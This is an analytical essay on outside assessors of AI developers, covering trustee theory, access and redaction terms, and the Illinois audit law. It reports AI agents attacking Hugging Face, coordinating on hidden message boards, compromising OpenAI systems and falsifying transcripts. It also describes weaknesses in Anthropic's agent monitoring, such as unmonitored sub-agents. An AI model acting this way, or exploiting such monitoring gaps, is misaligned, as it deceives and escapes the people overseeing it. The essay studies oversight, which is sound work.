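Alter calls a delegate appointed to enhance credibility a trustee. The principal chooses a trustee for its personal or professional reputation, gives it authority to decide by its own judgement or its profession's criteria, and empowers it to act for a beneficiary other than the principal. International courts are her main example. An ordinary agent, by contrast, has only the authority its principal lends it, and the principal can usually find a replacement.

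The difference affects how a principal can influence a delegate. A principal can threaten to cut an agent's budget, rewrite its mandate or replace it. Alter argues that these threats work poorly against a trustee, which may prefer being punished to making a decision that would ruin its reputation. A government that dislikes a court's ruling therefore tries to persuade the judges, or to convince the public that the ruling was improper. It may also keep the next dispute away from the court, which Alter thinks is far more likely than abolishing the court.

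Misconduct is also judged differently for a trustee than for an agent. An agent fails if it departs from its principal's wishes, but a trustee can defend doing so by arguing that it stayed within its jurisdiction and served the purpose for which it received its authority. For example, if METR reports that Anthropic's monitoring is poor, the fact that Anthropic had hoped for a better report doesn't make METR guilty of misconduct.

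Some critics doubt that trustees are so hard to influence. Paul Stephan, whom Alter quotes, argues that international judges know governments can replace them and so have an incentive not to upset the governments that nominate them. Other critics say a member state of the World Trade Organization has used appointments to put pressure on the judges of the organization's appeals body. Alter accepts that appointments matter. But she argues that the stronger claim, that judges censor themselves for fear of punishment, can't be tested, because a court that agrees with governments may issue the same rulings as one that fears them.

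The same problem will arise with embedded assessors. If METR publishes a mild report on Anthropic, readers won't be able to tell from the report alone whether the company was careful or METR was lenient to keep its access. METR's right to dispute redactions in public helps, because readers would see at least some disagreements.

Alter treats agents and trustees as the ends of a continuum, and the present assessors fall at different points on it. Anthropic chose METR partly for its reputation, and METR writes its findings by its own criteria for readers outside the company. METR is therefore well towards the trustee end, although its judgement does not determine what Anthropic does. Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, is closer to an agent. Assessors can also move along the continuum. Alter notes that a delegate that builds a reputation with the people it serves becomes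 more like a trustee, whatever its contract says.

### The governor's dilemma

A principal that appoints a trustee gives up control on purpose. *Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a principal may also lose control unintentionally to an intermediary, the party it delegates to. The paper sees the intermediary's power as the more fundamental problem, whereas standard theory attributes the difficulty to the intermediary's ability to exploit what its principal doesn't know. An intermediary with rare expertise or credibility can produce benefits that its principal can't get elsewhere, and can cause trouble by withholding them. This gives it leverage even over a principal that sees everything it does. The principal, which the paper calls the governor, can tighten control and reduce the intermediary's competence, or let that competence develop and risk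 losing control.

In the numerical example, a government might reduce the assessor's bias from 1 to 0 by dictating its methods and approving its staff. If the best investigators left and the error variance rose from 2 to 4, the expected loss would rise from 3 to 4, and the government would make worse decisions despite having removed the bias.

Credit rating agencies show how the dilemma can develop. Financial regulators relied on private ratings to set capital requirements for banks. After the financial crisis, many people concluded that the agencies had favoured private interests and failed badly at their job, yet regulators found them hard to replace. A state that relied on one or two AI assessors could end up in a similar position, because there are few to choose from. Paying for a state institute that could do the same work would reduce this dependence, but the institute and the private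 assessors would recruit from the same small pool of experts.

A developer usually knows more about its models than the assessor it hires, has far more money, and can end the assessor's access. But it can't easily produce an outsider's credibility. If METR left Anthropic and explained why, the company would lose credibility that its own staff could not replace. SecureBio had less to bargain with when OpenAI cut its testing time. Reputation may not explain the whole difference, since METR negotiated its terms after a summer of incidents and public pledges, but an assessor with a strong reputation can clearly ask for more.

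Dependence on experts also blurs responsibility. According to the record of a European Commission seminar with Majone, the Commission lacked the expertise to judge the discretionary choices its scientists made when assessing risks, so it was unclear who would take final responsibility if something went wrong. The suggested solution was for the head of an agency, typically a former scientist, to answer for the entire process, from analysing a risk to managing it. This conflicts with Kalkar and colleagues' proposal to keep assessors away from decisions about what their findings mean. Under their scheme, a regulator could blame a bad decision on the assessor's evidence, and the assessor could reply that it had decided nothing. Combining assessment and decision-making removes that excuse but concentrates authority in people whom few others can check.

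### Who is the principal?

A two-party theory of delegation leaves out the company under scrutiny. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among a regulator that makes a rule, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary that stands between them. For instance, Fairtrade International writes standards for producers. A separate organisation, FLOCERT, audits the producers, interprets the standards, resolves disputes about labels and reports its experience to the rule-makers.

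Regulators use intermediaries for their operational capacity, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The model also broadens the idea of capture, in which one party dominates another and stops it doing its job. People usually worry about companies capturing regulators, but a company can also capture the intermediary, hence the fear that developers and assessors will collude. An intermediary can capture the regulator, for example by persuading it to adopt rules that are cheap to audit from a desk. A regulator can also dominate an intermediary, or bring one in to create an illusion of action.

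*Enriching the RIT Framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) concludes from a volume of case studies that it matters who selects intermediaries and how. For AI assessors, that raises the question of who the principal is. Alter's practical test is to look for whoever has authority to change the terms of the delegation.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who can change the assessor's mandate |
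|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the assessor | Developer, in its safety framework | Developer |
| State licenses and appoints the assessor | State | State |
| State licenses the assessor; developer hires it | State, with the developer's framework on top | State and developer, each separately |

A developer that hires its own assessor is regulator, target and principal at once. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal allow for some overlap. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, an association regulates its own members. A single company is a more extreme case, because an association can at least side with most of its members against one of them. The roles are partly separated if the board hires the assessor to check the managers. The board is then the principal and management the target, which is roughly what the White House accord's board committee could achieve. This would work only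 to the extent that the directors were willing to delay a release from which the company expected to profit.

When a state appoints the assessor and sets its terms, the state is clearly the principal. This is also the kind of delegation in which the principal gives up least. In another article on courts, Alter (2008) distinguishes delegation that binds others from delegation that binds oneself, and finds that binding others is more common and less of a threat to sovereignty. A state that empowers assessors to rule on private companies is binding others, while a developer that agrees to obey an assessor is binding itself. It is therefore unsurprising that developers have been much more willing to give assessors access than to agree to obey them.

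The mixed arrangement could easily make the assessor less secure, even though neither party controls it alone, because a state and a developer with separate contracts can each punish it without the other's agreement. Governments that jointly appoint an international court have to agree among themselves before they can punish it, and Alter counts this among the reasons why judges are secure. Suppose the state requires the assessor to inspect raw logs and the developer's access agreement forbids it. If the assessor inspects the logs, the developer can end the agreement, and if it doesn't, the state can withdraw its licence. To avoid this, the state would have to remove the developer's power to dismiss the assessor or to narrow its access.

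Some doubt that a developer hiring its own assessor is a principal at all. Alter quotes a definition in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, under authority that the principal can revoke. An assessor that looks for faults its client would rather not publicise isn't acting on the client's behalf in any ordinary sense. The developer looks more like a customer buying an opinion that is useful only if other people believe it. Alter's trustee, who serves a beneficiary other than the principal, fits better than an agent, but even a trustee receives authority to make meaningful decisions.

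On Alter's terms, the public is the beneficiary, though it has also been suggested as the principal. Its safety is at stake, but it can't appoint METR, dismiss it or amend its contract. Alter complains that scholars sometimes move the label "principal" from governments to parliaments to voters, and so change whom the delegate should obey.

The three-party model avoids some of this difficulty because an intermediary needs no grant of authority. A campaign group that monitors a company uninvited can count as an intermediary. But because almost any actor qualifies, the model is more useful for classifying arrangements than for predicting which will work. The terms "principal" and "delegate" grow more useful as the assessor's decisions become binding. A developer that only lets METR investigate and publish its findings keeps all its authority over training and release, although it gives up some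 control over what outsiders know.

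## The power to inspect and to publish

A developer gives up more control to outside assessors the more they may see and ask for inside the company, and the more they may say afterwards without its permission. An assessor with wide access is still in effect a private consultant if it has no right to publish. If an assessor may publish anything but sees little, it can only comment on what the company chose to show it.

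### How much access a conclusion needs

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust:

- AAL-1: the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and speaks mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2: the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company.
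- AAL-3: the auditor goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage of systems and internal processes.
- AAL-4: the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything material.

An auditor's access should grow with the assurance level. Depending on the audit, it may include model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible as of January 2026.

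The example of the invented company whose monitors cover either 96% or 80% of agent sessions shows what the extra access is for. An AAL-1 auditor might check the arithmetic behind the company's 96%. An AAL-2 auditor, with session records and engineers to question, would have a good chance of discovering the unmonitored sub-agents. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that the records were complete and that nobody was running agents on machines that keep no records. Proving that there are no other logs is much harder than reading the available ones, which helps explain why AAL-4, the top of the scale, is still a research problem.

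Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as models and software change. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail.

### One person at Anthropic for three weeks

The METR employee who worked inside Anthropic in March 2026 attacked some of the company's systems for monitoring and restricting its AI agents. According to METR, an Anthropic staff member initiated the exercise, which was separate from the four-company risk assessment METR was running at about the same time.

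The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. According to Charnock and colleagues, some were gaps in coverage, including one that left sub-agents unmonitored, and others were weaknesses in the monitors' ability to recognise misbehaviour. METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor with only the company's documents would probably have missed it, which is good evidence for having assessors work inside the company.

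The design was narrow, though. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account mentions no test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person reviews it in time to prevent harm. The parties had only tentative plans for a follow-up. The design provided deep access to a few systems, but not the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that developers will agree to one-off reviews mainly when they expect to do well. Even if Anthropic agreed to this review for that reason, the findings were unflattering and METR still published them. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one employee from each spent three weeks stress-testing the company's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. They also found new vulnerabilities, which METR reported on 22 October.

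### Six days at OpenAI

The earlier visit to OpenAI was to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and added the last question, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

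The agreement barred the investigators from assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies. It also excluded earlier incidents in training, where agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report therefore covers the agents' actions at length, with very little on how the company came to allow them.

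Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted in their drafts that this material was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the second return visit, they were given 1,196 transcripts to read, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In total, they spent six days there, read or processed about 1,300 different transcripts with raw chains of thought, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check for missing material, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

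The extra visits changed earlier findings as well as adding new ones. For example, METR had thought that one term in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

Some weaknesses remained. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction but could not rule it out. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, so even an honest company can hand over corrupted evidence. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

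The day before it agreed these terms, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff and read most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, and how its behaviour had arisen in training was out of scope.

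### Parity of access, and who settles a refusal

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors the same access as the employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Assessors should be able to test live systems, question staff and read internal records, so that they can check each source against the others.

Parity with employees' access is a sensible default. It saves the parties from arguing about every document, and a developer can hardly claim that information is too dangerous for an outsider to see if dozens of its employees see it daily. But employees may have less access than an investigation requires. When METR could not run the main model from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI explained that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. A parity rule would have allowed that refusal. A commenter on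 the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's researchers away from the model permanently.

Assessors will also make some requests that the contract doesn't cover. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer grant these unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the assessor the reason. At present, the developer decides whether its own reason is good enough. The arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues propose could decide instead, but nobody has set one up.

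For now, an assessor's best response to a refusal is to report it. METR's experience suggests that this can work, since OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts after METR wrote down what a smaller set lacked. It helps if the developer can't delete the complaint. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact other non-public information, so it might have removed a complaint about a particular missing file.

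Inspection powers also include the right to decide when to look and for how long. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence. They cite the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the unannounced inspections that are standard in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. Surprise visits would be harder at an AI company, which might need to vet the visitors, prepare secure devices or even pause a large training run. A permanent team avoids most of these problems, but it may grow too friendly with the developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that the team's off-site coworkers periodically review its findings. Kalkar and colleagues are more wary of embedding evaluators at all, because they think it normalises evaluation on the developer's terms.

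### What the developer may remove

Anyone who grants access to trade secrets will want to read the report before the public does. The important question is what the developer may then take out. The OpenAI investigation gave the company much more power over the text than either Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 or Charnock and colleagues' recommendations would:

| | OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | Amodei's proposal | Charnock and colleagues |
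|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Security-sensitive, commercially sensitive or legally privileged information, and third parties' confidences | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
| Unfavourable findings | Removable if not already public | Not removable merely because they are unfavourable | Not removable merely because they are unfavourable |
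| Control of the text | METR writes; OpenAI comments and redacts | Evaluators publish key findings without editorial control by the company | Evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI showed some restraint in limiting what METR could publish. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The public version still reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which a company would be unlikely to publicize by choice.

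Developers can also influence a report in less visible ways than redaction. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in places. METR says in a footnote that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The footnote confirms that concern about future access can influence a report. But given what METR did publish, the LessWrong commenter goes too far in claiming that the report was not independent "in any sense" because OpenAI could delete what it disliked and refuse access next time.

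The four-company pilot earlier in the year had better terms because METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide report. However, Charnock and colleagues note that some supporting context was removed from the report without each omission being marked.

Amodei's list of permitted redactions is narrower than OpenAI's general right, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. A developer could argue that the share of agent sessions it monitors reveals how many agents it runs and what it spends on monitoring. It might then delete the 80% figure and leave only the finding that coverage falls short. Readers would know there was a problem but not how large it was. Something similar happened with METR's November report on Anthropic, which kept its conclusions but had most of its evidence redacted. Narrow grounds for redaction are therefore a weaker limit than they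 seem if the developer alone decides what they cover. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public is a partial remedy, because METR can say that a deletion was unjustified but not what the deleted passage said.

An exit clause goes further than redaction because it lets the developer stop publication of the findings entirely. Suppose three of ten assessments uncover serious problems. If the developers exit from two of those three, the public sees eight reports, only one of which describes serious problems, and would estimate the rate of such problems at 12.5% instead of 30%. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of the clause in which the public still learns the purpose and dates of every assessment. Readers would then notice that two assessments had no reports and could guess why. But if developers also exited from two clean assessments to protect trade secrets, four would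 have no report, and readers couldn't tell which two had gone badly. Exit clauses may persuade nervous developers to take part in a trial, but Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee not to block findings.

### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to be nervous. People who work inside a company overhear conversations and notice systems unrelated to their assignment. They also pick up undocumented know-how, such as how the engineers approach a difficult problem, and a contract can't make them forget it. Details of how monitoring fails are useful to anyone who wants to evade it. Hackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

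However, most of these reasons justify limits on what information leaves the building much more strongly than limits on what an assessor sees inside it. Other fields separate the two. In American patent cases, experts inspect a company's source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems and a lockable office. Remote testing can be riskier than on-site inspection, because it may require sending credentials for a secret model over the internet. Charnock and colleagues argue that an embedded assessor bound by strict enough rules on future employment could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor.

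Legal exposure is harder to limit, because a court could order the disclosure of an assessor's notes whatever the contract says about secrecy. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach of the bank's systems. The contract can at least require the assessor to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid creating evidence that could hurt it in court by refusing to be assessed.

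Assessors also need protection, because attacking a company's live monitoring looks much like an ordinary intrusion if the company later disputes what it authorised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and they would preserve any whistleblowing rights assessors have. A private promise can't bind a third party whose systems a test damages. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create safe harbours too, provided victims can still hold someone liable.

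### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor's access to staff depends on whether the staff feel free to talk. This became a public issue on 8 October 2026, when Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang released a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI had dismissed the three safety researchers the week before. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

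Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He suspected that the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied ever doing. Wang did not tie her own dismissal to evaluators, but she said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

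Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust", and that their misconduct went beyond sharing that information. It said it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

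Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain a secret system to investigators must constantly judge how much to explain, and may sincerely disagree with the employer about where the limit was. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both sides.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, but on a narrower assignment than METR had proposed. The effect on other employees is harder to observe. Charnock and colleagues note that even in ordinary circumstances, staff may withhold information from reviewers or alter what they tell them for psychological, organisational or legal reasons. An engineer who has watched three colleagues leave might well answer an assessor's questions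 truthfully but volunteer nothing.

### Whether publication is enough

Some people hope that publication alone will discipline developers. They reason that a company could lose customers, recruits and political goodwill over a critical report, so it would fix its problems before the assessor wrote about them.

So far there is only modest evidence that publishing findings leads developers to fix problems. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious flaws that METR found in March, but METR had reported them privately before publishing, and an Anthropic employee had asked for the test. This is good evidence that inspection helps a company that wants to know its weaknesses, but little evidence of how publication would affect a company that doesn't. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing, but by its own account the attack had already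 caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so it is hard to credit METR's report with much of the change.

Publication without inspection can mislead. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. Yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face. A small unmonitored share of traffic can contain most of the danger, and only someone with access can find out what is in it.

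Only developers that give assessors access face publicity from the resulting reports, and they may stop granting access if the publicity harms them enough. Customers or governments could change this by treating a missing report as a bad sign, but a missing report attracts little attention while reports are rare.

In addition to publicity, Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, a senior employee who is accountable for the response, and a public reply stating which recommendations the company will adopt and how. They would also let assessors take serious unresolved concerns to the board. Regular reports would be better than a single one because the assessor could check whether the company had kept its earlier promises.

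Publication probably works best on flaws that are embarrassing and cheap to fix. Unmonitored sub-agents may well be such a flaw. A company is more likely to contest a finding if fixing the flaw would delay a profitable release. If the assessor reports that coverage is 80% and the developer replies that sub-agents were never part of the rule, nobody is responsible for telling the public which is right.

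## The power to apply and interpret rules

To decide whether a developer complied, an assessor needs a rule, evidence of what the developer did, and an interpretation of the rule that determines which evidence is relevant. The assessor must also decide how certain it has to be before declaring a breach, and in what form to report the result.

### Reviewing a developer against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed guide to this work. It describes voluntary reviews in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. A separate kind of review covers the quality of the framework. By the time the paper appeared in May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

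Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) score well on risk management, compliance work, reputation and confidentiality, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know a great deal about it, but they had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper was written. Consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms have weaknesses too. The paper's more ambitious options pair an accounting firm with an evaluator or other specialists. Such a pairing seems right for the invented company whose monitors cover either 96% or 80% of agent sessions, because an accountant would ask how the company defines its coverage figure and an evaluator would know that agents launch sub-agents.

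Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, which would reveal very different things about that company:

| Tier | Examples | What it could show in the monitoring case |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management | Who is responsible for monitoring |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | How the company defines coverage, if it wrote a definition down |
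| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, meetings | That engineers leave sub-agents out of the count |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | 20,000 sub-agent sessions without a monitor |

In the paper's "minimalist" review, an accounting firm examines only structural evidence, and the company has to disclose only that a review took place. Such a review would almost certainly miss the sub-agents, and the company could still announce that it had been reviewed. This may be useful practice for a first attempt, but it gives the public very little.

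The simplest way to state findings is to grade each commitment as the framework words it. The grade can be pass or fail, a degree of compliance, or the reviewer's confidence that the company complied. This takes few resources and is easy to follow, but the grades depend heavily on how the reviewer reads the text. Alternatively, someone can translate the framework into controls, which are specific measures that the company either has or hasn't put in place, and the reviewer can test a random selection of them. A third method is to grade the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale, though Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review.

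Controls are easier to check, but whoever writes them does much of the interpreting. Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write them before the review starts. Suppose the control is "a monitor is attached to every session that an employee starts". This doesn't cover sub-agents, so the company passes even if it doesn't monitor them. To have real power to apply the rule, a reviewer would need to be able to reject a control that is narrower than the commitment behind it.

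When an assessor checks only a sample of sessions, its finding can depend on the threshold of proof. Suppose confirming that a monitor worked takes an engineer's time, so the assessor checks only 400 ordinary sessions, chosen at random. It finds that 372 of them, or 93%, had a working monitor, but the rule requires 95%. A company that covered 95% of all its sessions would do this badly in about one sample in twenty. The result therefore counts heavily against a company that has to prove it complied, but an assessor that must be nearly certain before declaring a breach should check more sessions. Homewood and colleagues don't set a threshold, but they allow a reviewer to report that it lacks the information to decide.

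The proposed benefits of external audits are better compliance and more assurance for people inside and outside the company. Research on other kinds of audit found that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect one, and that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A benefit more specific to AI is that evidence of a rival keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to cut corners, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

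Outside reviews require fees and staff time, and they create a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers can also be too lenient or too strict. They have a commercial reason to be lenient with a large client, but they also have a reputation to protect. Most of the paper's evidence on these points comes from other industries, so the size of the benefits at an AI developer is still a guess.

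A developer that fails its review could delay nothing, or it could delay certain steps, such as a release, until it complies in a few key areas or in every area. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company required to comply only in key areas could decide where it falls short by selecting the findings it agrees with. If a reviewer reported 80% compliance, the company could reject that finding and carry on, so the developer's interpretation still prevails in a voluntary review of this kind.

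### What Illinois will require from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes the review compulsory. The audit requirement applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

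That section requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. They include how it identifies dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased models, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A rule about monitoring internal agents would fit under internal use. Because the developer must comply with its framework, the auditor has to apply the company's own rules as well as the state's. The audit also covers the reports the developer must publish with new models and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk are true.

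This leaves developers with a good deal of influence over what auditors will check. Anthropic supported the bill. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI also endorsed it and, on the day it passed the Illinois House, released a governance framework designed to align with the laws of Illinois, California and New York.

An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires evaluators as subcontractors could therefore qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

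The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. A complete ban on notes would make it hard for the auditor to reconcile 120,000 session records.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any "material deviations", and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". If a rule required 95% coverage, 94.8% would presumably count as substantial compliance and 80% probably wouldn't, but the auditor has to decide where the threshold is. TechNet, a coalition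 of technology executives, objected that Illinois would in effect require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". That fairly describes some of the work, although financial auditors routinely decide what is material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it, with redactions and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. A bad finding carries no penalty in itself. The developer can face a civil penalty for failing to have the audit done or to comply with its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue for it. For a framework violation, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the developer broke its framework. The audit report would be useful evidence, but the Act does not make the auditor's conclusion binding on the attorney general, the court or the company.

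If the company announced 96% coverage in good faith, on a reasonable reading of its rule, it would not be liable under the Act for a misleading statement about compliance. The Act has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework, so a court that counted sub-agents could still find the company in breach.

### Whose reading prevails

OpenAI has already had a dispute of this kind. In February 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and announced that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped one set of these safeguards, those against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. The group claimed that OpenAI had also broken California law, which prohibits misleading statements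 about compliance.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Its safety report on the model had said that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work unaided for long periods. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the newsletter modelrepublic, calls the episode an evasion of the rules and adds that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to assess that kind of autonomy.

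OpenAI's interpretation may well be what its drafters meant. But the company published its clarification in the report on the model whose release depended on that interpretation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

A developer usually knows best what its rule was supposed to mean, but its stake in the outcome makes it a poor choice to interpret the rule. An assessor has less at stake and knows the facts, so it is a better candidate to interpret the rule first. However, two assessors might read identical wording differently. METR might count sub-agents at one company while an accounting firm excluded them at another. A regulator or a court could give both companies the same answer and has a better claim to public authority, but it would be slow. By the time a court ruled on a 2028 audit, the company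 might have replaced both the agents and the monitors.

One workable arrangement would let the assessor's interpretation stand unless a regulator or court overturned it. The assessor's report would include the developer's objections beside that interpretation. The developer could still redefine "session", but only for later periods. In the monitoring case, the company would be in breach at 80% this year and could openly exclude sub-agents next year. Illinois partly does this by requiring a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't settle whether a "clarification" like OpenAI's counts as a material modification.

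This arrangement wouldn't let the assessor fill gaps in a company's framework. If the framework never mentioned monitoring, for example, the assessor couldn't rule that the company should have monitored its agents.

### Meta's Oversight Board

For more than five years, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has let an outside body, the Oversight Board, make binding rulings under Meta's own rules. In Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company promised to promptly implement the Board's decisions on individual pieces of content. The Board began work in 2020. It reviews selected appeals and decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. An independent trust pays its members.

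The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. These recommendations don't bind Meta, but it has committed to answer each one publicly within 30 days. The Board can therefore tell Meta what its rule means for a given post, while Meta keeps control of the rule. In practice, a ruling can have some influence beyond the post it concerns, because the Board's panels generally defer to past decisions and Meta extends a ruling to identical content in a parallel context "when feasible".

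On paper, Meta has a respectable record of following both the Oversight Board's decisions and its recommendations. Meta said in 2024 that it had implemented every decision and most of the recommendations. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that the Board has made more than 300 recommendations since January 2021 and that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of them. The Board counts a recommendation as implemented only after Meta provides proof. Meta's labels for AI-generated content, introduced in 2024, followed a Board recommendation.

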